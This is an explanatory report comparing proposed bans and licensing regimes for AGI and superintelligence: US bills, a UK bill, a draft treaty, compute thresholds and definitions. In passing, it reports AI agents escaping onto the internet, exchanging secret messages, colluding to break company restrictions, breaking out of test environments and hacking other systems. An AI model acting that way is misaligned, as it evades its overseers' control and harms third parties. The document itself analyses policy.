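# Banning AGI and superintelligence outright, or licensing their development

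## What a ban and a license each do

Governments that want to restrain the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) can broadly either ban it or license it. A ban forbids everyone to build it, and nobody can apply for permission. Under licensing, building it is forbidden in general, but the government gives permission to named applicants who qualify. The best-known proposals in 2023 were for licensing. By 2026 some members of the US Congress wanted a ban, but their bill also contains a licensing system, and the two strategies are harder to tell apart than their names suggest.

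### The systems at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but researchers disagree on the exact threshold. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten equally weighted abilities taken from human intelligence testing, such as reasoning and working memory. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Other definitions include no test, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reviews several of them and finds fault with each. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats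 ban on superintelligent AI*. A law against AGI might therefore forbid a future product or one already on sale, depending on which definition its drafters chose.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a public call for a ban organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a lower bar. In their summary, the term covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches people AGI, so a ban on superintelligence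 with this wording would forbid AGI as well.

Because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, drafters often restrict an input instead, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose two thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

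A good recent AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the upper threshold, and a thousand chips would take 12 days. A single chip could reach the lower threshold in four months. Neither threshold is high by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper threshold. They also note that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold restrains them less each year.

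### Why a license also forbids

In law, a license begins with a prohibition, although people often speak of it as the permissive option. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI of powers the US government already has, describes one example, US export controls. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, including advanced AI chips, that nobody may export, or export to certain countries, without a license from the department. A licensing system for AI could apply the same default to hardware, the training of a model, and its release. At each point, officials would have to find developers who never applied, just as they would have to find violators under a ban.

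A duty to report is weaker than a license because the developer must inform the government but doesn't need its approval. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results.

Bans also vary in how long they last. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a stated date or when a stated exit condition (a finding or event) is met. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, has an exit condition instead of a date. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacted legislation to safeguard the public from AI.

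Bans and licenses both forbid by default, but they differ in four features of the rule. One is whether any applicant can obtain permission, and another is who grants it. The data center bill leaves that decision to Congress, which would have to pass a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Sanders and Casar would hand the rules for advanced AI to a new cabinet-level department with a board of expert advisers. Scher and colleagues would give the final say to a council whose first members are the United States and China. The Statement on Superintelligence requires broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in before anyone lifts the ban, but it doesn't name anyone to judge whether either exists.

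Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated what evidence a license should require in late 2025 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark wants developers, like drug companies, to satisfy independent experts that the benefits of their product outweigh the harms. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ball replied that aviation regulators ask for many specific assurances about parts and processes, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed, but added that the government also wants overall figures, such as the average number of flight hours between failures. Both kinds of evidence depend on knowing how a product fails.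 According to Tegmark, most scientists in the field have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than people, so an applicant for a superintelligence license would currently have little such evidence to submit.

The last feature is whether the law treats trying to build superintelligence as a wrong or as a risk for officials to manage. Sanders and Casar treat it as a wrong. Their bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to the sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies with what they call the corporate death penalty. Such language is partly meant to create stigma, so that moral disapproval deters people beyond any legal penalty. A license can hardly create that stigma, because the authority that punishes unlicensed work also approves licensed work of the same kind.

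### From permanent ban to registration

Real and proposed rules fall along a scale, from those that nobody can satisfy to those that ask only for information.

| Rule | Case | Can a developer obtain permission? | Who decides, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | The ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar | No | Nobody, unless Congress repeals the law |
| Ban with an exit condition | The statement of the Future of Life Institute | Not until the ban ends for everyone | No named body; scientific consensus and public buy-in |
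| License nobody can yet obtain | The pause on advanced AI in the same Sanders–Casar bill | Not until a new department exists and has issued rules | The department, after reviewing developers' plans and models |
| License routinely granted | US certification of aircraft | Yes | The Federal Aviation Administration, on evidence that designs and parts meet its standards |
| Registration without approval | Reporting under the 2023 executive order | The developer needs none | Nobody; the Commerce Department receives the reports |

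One bill belongs in two rows, as both a ban and a license. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, once the new department had made its rules, developers of advanced AI would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, which is a license. Until the department opened, the rule would work as a ban. The ban's length would depend partly on how quickly Congress funded and staffed the department, which has little to do with whether the systems are safe. Depending on the size of a training run, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would likewise ban it, require approval for it or do neither.

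People talk past each other about the policies in the middle of the scale. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark defended a statement that calls for a prohibition, then said that the law he had in mind would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show that their systems met safety standards, and the regulator would turn them away if they could not. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark did not object. If no developer can meet the standard today, a license and a ban with an exit condition stop the same projects. They differ once somebody produces good evidence of safety. The ban then ends for every developer, including the careless ones, whereas under licensing the regulator lets only the developer that produced the evidence proceed, on terms it can later withdraw.

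### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to the bills of 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and have the authority to "take that license away," the news outlet Cheddar reported. Senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the same hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Six days later OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The body would inspect, audit and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or compute, while smaller projects would need no license. In the same piece, Altman and two co-founders argued against trying to stop superintelligence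 altogether. They said the gains are so large, and the cost of building it falls so steadily, that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. This worry is fair, but it also applies to some degree to their own proposal, since an international licensing body would have to find hidden projects too. A license adds a lawful route for the largest companies, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Altman's interest in licensing later faded, and by May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," Fortune (2025) reported.

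The call for a ban grew later that year. The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. In Congress, Sanders introduced the data center moratorium in March 2026, and on 3 September he and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.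 Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said the issue needed a more measured approach.

### Four tests for a rule

A legislator choosing among such rules can judge each by its enforceability, political durability, resistance to erosion, and effect on legal research, though these criteria conflict with one another.

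A rule is enforceable if officials can detect a violation in time and punish it. Rules about compute are fairly enforceable because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A ban on superintelligence defined by its abilities affects far fewer people, but it is much harder to enforce because officials may learn what a system can do only after somebody has trained it. Legislators can make a rule easier to enforce by drawing it more broadly, but the broader rule will usually have less support and prevent more research.

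A rule is politically durable if it can win enough support to become law and then survive a change of government. Mildness alone does not make a rule durable. The reporting duty of 2023 was about as mild as a rule can be, and it lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. A mild statute might last longer, since statutes are harder to undo than executive orders. The public may favor sterner measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. However, the institute was polling on its own proposal, and respondents can agree with a principle without giving anything up.

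Erosion is the weakening of a rule through exemptions, delay, reinterpretation, non-enforcement or withdrawal. A durable rule can still erode, because it can remain law while losing its force. A licensing system may last partly because the companies that hold licenses are content with it. But those companies deal with the regulator every week, and over the years the regulator may come to serve them, which economists call regulatory capture. The regulator can also accept slightly weaker evidence with each application. A ban offers fewer such opportunities, so the pressure is to change the definition of what it forbids or to repeal it. Foreign competition is the most likely source of that pressure. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

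Effect on legal research means how the rule affects work that nobody meant to stop, especially work on making AI safe. Ball's main objection to the Statement falls under this test. He argued that to learn whether a superintelligent system is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do so, and that group would hold a dangerous monopoly. He told critics that he would have kept quiet about a statement that said "never." He was worried by the words about proving safety first, because they make the end of the ban depend on research that the ban itself may prevent. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, answered that its loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own forecast a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in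 that time. This answer is good while the forbidden systems are far off, but it gets weaker as ordinary research comes closer to producing them, which is when the safety research that Ball wants to protect would be most valuable.

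## The bans and licensing laws now proposed

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had drafted at least five bills to restrain the most capable AI (frontier AI), and a British MP had brought forward another. None had become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then, so the American sponsors will have to start again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, expect Democrats to retake Congress in January. That should help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats, but President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

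The proposals differ most in when a developer would first need permission. Some would require it before training begins and others only before release. A few would let developers go ahead unless officials step in.

### The proposed bans

The Statement on Superintelligence is the least like a law of all the proposals. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support, and it specifies no agency, penalty or threshold. This probably made it easier for people as far apart as Hinton and Bannon to sign, but legislators who want a ban have had to work out those details themselves.

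Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI, which they define as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

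A charter is permission for a company, somewhat like a bank's charter, rather than for a particular model, so the department would judge the developer before judging anything it had made. The plan a company must submit before development may turn out to be only a filing, but the charter is a license, because a company could not lawfully start without one. Building superintelligence would stay illegal even for a company with a charter.

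The sponsors may have moved the line between the ban and the charters while drafting the bill. In their summary of 3 September, the ban covered AI that would "match or exceed" human performance. Stan describes the later bill text as covering AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. If Stan's paraphrase is exact, AI that only matches human performance would need a charter but would not be permanently banned.

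Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," Roll Call reported. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This could be the broadest part of the bill, because some existing systems may already qualify. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Such agents could very likely deceive people. A court or the new department would have to decide how much deception makes a product illegal.

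According to the same announcement, even under the permanent ban the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to their own promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar statements in 2025. Each company would judge for itself whether that had happened. The bill would take that judgment away from them and stop the work first.

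Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, which had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Cerón Uribe thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and concluded that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These statements show that some people inside the laboratories are concerned, but we can't tell from a handful of volunteered endorsements how common that concern is.

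Britain also has a ban bill, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sponsors it, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The House of Commons had set 13 November for the bill's second reading, when MPs consider the principle of a bill. The government's position matters more than the number of supporters because backbenchers' bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time. Interest in the subject goes beyond Sobel's supporters. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported on 18 November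 that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was calling for regulation of advanced AI.

A British ban would have some practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the forbidden work to another country, which a treaty is meant to prevent.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the only one of these proposals that starts with more than one government. Governments are not negotiating it, but if the Sanders–Casar bill passed, American diplomats would have to pursue an agreement of roughly this kind and would need a draft to work from.

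### The licensing and testing bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, three of the other American bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Of the three, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act creates a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so the bill could change less for developers than it seems to. A statute would still be harder for a later president to drop. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December as part of what his press release, carried by the Targeted News Service, called a major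 AI safety package.

Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had set out some of the thinking behind the MONITOR Act in September. Schiff argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He was glad that the biggest AI companies wanted regulation, and he thought one of the most promising ideas was to put truly independent monitors inside them. He considered legislation necessary because it would bind every company. The Act relies on independent verification organizations, outside both the government and the developers, to examine the models. Their independence will depend partly on who picks and pays them. If the developers do, a strict verifier may struggle to find customers.

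The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, Hashim and colleagues report. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and the draft about two weeks later.

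The SAFE draft differs from a licensing law in who has to act. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until a regulator approves it, so an overworked or undecided regulator stops releases by doing nothing. The SAFE draft lets the secretary block a model, so the secretary's indecision does not stop a release. The difference shrinks if evaluators must finish their tests before a company may deploy, because a slow test then delays release as a slow approval would.

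In its most unusual provision, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development, in which AI systems improve their successors without people directing the work. Once the draft became law, officials could impose such a ban without a new vote in Congress, which would make it faster than the Sanders–Casar approach, but they could also relax it without one.

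The secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. Until then, the government would have to rely almost entirely on the emergency power. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes that power as a targeted one for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said in the announcement that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text from experts and the relevant committees, so the details, including the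 delay, could change.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is older and milder. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the draft's part on frontier AI as a separate bill on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. This was only seven weeks after the discussion draft, which is very fast for Congress. The bill as introduced would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies that version as H.R. 9925.

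Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues rank it as the least prescriptive of the three. Without an agreed federal standard to point to, officials could hesitate to block a model, and the developer would have something to argue about in court. The bill also lost its formal Republican backing with the revision, at least for now. Obernolte is not on the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

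The fifth and oldest American bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying.

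The program resembles a license but sets no standard that a model must pass. The department would test a model and give the developer a formal report on the risks, but it could not refuse deployment because of bad results. A developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release the model the day after receiving an alarming report. The senators mainly want information from the program. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test data. The program would also develop options, up to and including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

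One reasonable argument for this order of events is that legislators would see test results before deciding what a license should require, so they would be less likely to write standards that made no sense. However, it would also take longer. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the recommendations would arrive in late February 2028, and Congress would then have to pass a second law.

The senators have become more impatient since they wrote it, and in September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Axios). Swarms of AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and systems, and the senators wrote that these incidents had removed lingering doubts about what such agents can do. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election.

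### Permission to train and permission to release

The MONITOR Act and the other three testing bills would not require developers to get approval before training a model. Only the Sanders–Casar bill and the draft treaty would require this for systems short of superintelligence. Under the bill, a company would first need its charter. The treaty would require approval for medium-sized training runs and ban the largest.

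The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to worry about what models do before release. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in her office's announcement that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Developers test models before releasing them, so a developer whose model broke out of a test environment might not yet have applied for permission to release it. In the case of the 1,000 agents, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A licensing system that began at release would have done little during those two weeks.

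The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deploying a system as giving people access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it openly. A company that kept its best model in-house and used it to design the next one would not be deploying it. The company would still have to take part in the testing program, because that duty applies even to developers who have only taken steps to start a training run. The SAFE draft goes further, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Even that might sometimes be too late, since a model could escape during the tests.

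Approval before training would cover this gap, but officials would have to judge a system that did not exist yet. They could examine the company's security, its testing plans and the amount of compute it meant to use, but they could not measure what the model would be able to do. In effect they would be licensing the developer's precautions, which is roughly what a charter does. Requiring permission to train would therefore help keep careless companies out, but it would be much less useful for telling a safe design from a dangerous one. Doing both would require a second decision once the model existed, as Sanders and Casar propose.

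Max Tegmark's comparison with drugs, from his debate with Dean Ball, helps show how the two decisions could fit together. In the United States, a drug company may make a new compound and study it in the laboratory, but it must go to the regulator before testing it on people and again before selling it. The first step comes at the point where outsiders could get hurt. For most software, that point is release. If an AI system can get out of the laboratory by itself, that point comes earlier, perhaps during training, and Tegmark's analogy supports a stricter law than the MONITOR Act.

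### Objections to the bans and to the licensing bills

The most common objection to a ban is that China would keep developing the technology. Cappelletti calls this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Trump made it at the United Nations in September, when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and said the United States and China could do the same for AI.

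This is a good argument for a treaty, but the bill's pause would begin at once, while American diplomats were still trying to persuade other countries. Reagan and Gorbachev, by contrast, agreed to give up missiles together. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he answered that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. That is a reason to make a rule compulsory, but not a reason for one country to adopt it alone. Drafters could make the pause depend on Chinese participation, as a treaty would, but then there would be no pause until China agreed. Sanders and Casar evidently prefer to stop first, and whether they are right depends on how long the United States could pause without losing a lead that it values.

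Ball's objection that a ban may prevent the research needed to lift it applies directly to the Statement on Superintelligence. It applies less to the Sanders–Casar ban, which is permanent and would not end when the evidence arrives. It also applies to the pause on advanced AI, since researchers who needed to train systems using more than 10^25 operations would have to wait for the department to open.

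Tegmark replied that developers should carry the burden of proof. Of the American bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to that idea, although Tegmark was defending a call for prohibition. The government-set standards in the SAFE draft could develop into something like the aviation rules Ball preferred, if engineers learn which assurances matter for AI. Ball and Tegmark therefore disagreed more about what should happen while nobody knows how to check the most dangerous systems than about whether a regulator should check them. Tegmark would keep those systems off the market in the meantime, but Ball fears this would hold back the people trying to learn how to check them.

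Some opponents of licensing want no new federal restraint at all. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules, Solender reported. In a social media post that Solender cites, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. The question is worth answering, because a company that asks for a licensing system may expect to be one of the few that get a license. Jacobs replies that companies already write their own rules. An industry that might have too much influence over a regulator has even more when there is no regulator. But this reply doesn't help small developers, who can do as they like now and might not be able to afford the tests.

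Supporters of a ban make nearly the opposite complaint, that licensing does too little. In a statement quoted by Stan, Sanders compared AI development to a car speeding toward a cliff, whose driver needs to do more than slow down a little. To someone who thinks the next few models could be catastrophic, a license to build them under supervision only slows the car. The licensing camp mostly answers that its bills are more likely to become law. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender points out, so sponsors need support from both parties. The SAFE draft and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill each have one Republican backer, while the Sanders–Casar bill came from the left of Congress. But one Republican in each chamber is far from enough, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had waited a year in the Senate by the time its sponsors asked for a vote. The licensing camp's argument is plausible,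 but Congress has not yet provided any evidence for it.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares what each proposal would require of a developer at the two points where a government could step in.

| Proposal | Before training | Before release | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence forbidden until conditions hold | The same | Nobody named | Public petition |
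| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence forbidden; advanced AI paused, then a charter and a plan | Approval of each advanced system | New Department of AI | Unveiled 23 September; lapses with this Congress |
| Sobel's UK bill | Superintelligence forbidden | The same | Parliament, which could repeal the ban | Backbencher's bill without government support |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Largest runs forbidden; approval for middling runs | Restraint falls mainly on training | Council that begins with the United States and China | Research institute's draft |
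| MONITOR Act | No approval | Approval | Commerce regulator, with independent verifiers | Announced 3 December; lapses with this Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | No approval, but officials may limit the growth of capabilities or inputs | Government tests, also before internal use; power to block | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | No approval | Independent verification; power to block | Commerce regulator | Revised by Trahan; lapses with this Congress |
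| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Duty to take part in testing | Participation, whatever the results | Energy Department tests; Congress decides what follows | Sponsors asked for a vote in September; lapses with this Congress |

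## Defining what is forbidden or needs a license

Developers need to know which systems a ban covers to obey it, and officials need to know before they can charge anyone with breaking it. Drafters have tried defining the forbidden systems by the harm they could do, how capable they are compared with people, the compute used to train them, and abilities that are likely to appear before superintelligence does. Most proposals combine several of these definitions because each has a serious weakness on its own.

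### By what a system could do to a government

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, without mentioning human intelligence. Section 3 covers any AI system that could seriously harm British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The Sanders–Casar clause on disempowering humanity is similar. According to Cappelletti, by 23 September it also covered humanity's destruction.

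A definition by outcome describes what people fear. Under it, a system that beat every professor in an exam but could not circumvent a police force would be legal, while a much narrower system that was good at sabotage might not be. Nobody has shown that an AI product now on sale could neutralize the British army, but weaker verbs such as "circumvent" cause more trouble. A criminal can circumvent the police just by not getting caught, and the draft does not make clear whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. On the broadest reading, a hacking agent that could damage the power grid and evade the police would be covered, and some present systems may be close to that. A court would probably read the clause more narrowly because the maximum penalty is life imprisonment, but a developer's lawyers couldn't be sure.

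*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if a law forbids whatever could cause human extinction, the only conclusive evidence of a violation is extinction, which would leave nobody to enforce the law. The lawyer concludes that the law has to act on features that appear earlier. US export controls already work this way, because supplying restricted software without a license is an offense whatever the supplier intended.

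The lawyer is right about the evidence, but ControlAI's draft would apply before a superintelligence exists. Section 7 makes it an offense to intentionally do work designed to develop or facilitate the development of one, or to do work with reckless disregard for the risk of either. Under section 8, a court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work had led to "a material improvement" in one of several listed skills. A prosecutor would therefore rarely have to prove what a finished system could do to the army. Courts would decide most cases using the list of skills, and section 3 would mainly explain the reason for the list.

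### By comparison with people

Sanders and Casar seem to have changed their main definition within three weeks. Their 3 September summary covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks," and any that engineers could easily modify to reach that level. Reports on the 23 September bill describe a narrower definition. Cappelletti and Roll Call both refer to a system that exceeds human cognition, so the bill almost certainly drops the word "match." If Stan is also right that the bill refers to "most" domains or tasks, a system would now have to beat people at a majority of them rather than just a broad range.

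The earlier wording very plausibly covered models already on sale. A broad range need not be a majority, and a model that equaled people at translation, programming, legal research and exam questions would be fairly broad. In a case about GPT-5, a prosecutor could have cited the abilities on which it did well in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and OpenAI could have cited its score of zero for storing new memories. But if engineers could easily have given it the ability to store memories, the phrase about easy modification would have weakened that defense. OpenAI would find Astra even harder to defend, since its president has said that the model could count as AGI.

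Dropping "match" helps, but it leaves unclear whose performance a system must exceed. A model may be better at tax law than nearly everyone alive and still be worse than a good tax lawyer. There is also no official list of cognitive tasks, so nobody can say what "most" of them would be. A system could fairly easily reach a majority if each kind of writing counted as a separate task, but might not if all writing counted as one.

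The Statement on Superintelligence covers only systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This keeps present products legal, but a system could probably become very dangerous before it met that test. A developer could also evade the definition by finding a few ordinary tasks that its system did badly.

### By training compute

Compute is the only quantity in these proposals that a developer can calculate before starting work. The pause and the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill apply at 10^25 operations, which would take about 116 days on a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The treaty by Scher and colleagues sets lower limits, requiring approval starting at 10^22 operations and prohibiting anything above 10^24. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill starts at 10^26, although the Energy Secretary could replace that definition by rule, with Congress's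 approval, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

These thresholds are clear, but they conflict. A new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, at roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal under the treaty. The Sanders–Casar threshold is 2.5 times as large as that run, and the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold is 25 times as large.

A fixed compute threshold also gets out of date. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth as many. A developer could then build a model as capable as those Congress meant to cover and stay far below the threshold.

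A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance is close to the best-known published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every eight months. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, performance that took 10^25 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or about 1.3 × 10^24.

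Developers can also improve a model's performance after training, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. A training threshold does not count the compute used for this, or for running a thousand copies of a model together. How much training this extra compute can replace depends on the task, so the last row of the table assumes a factor of ten.

| Assumption | Training compute needed after two years | After five years |
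|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| Halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Halves every 8 months, and longer reasoning replaces nine-tenths of training | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^21 |

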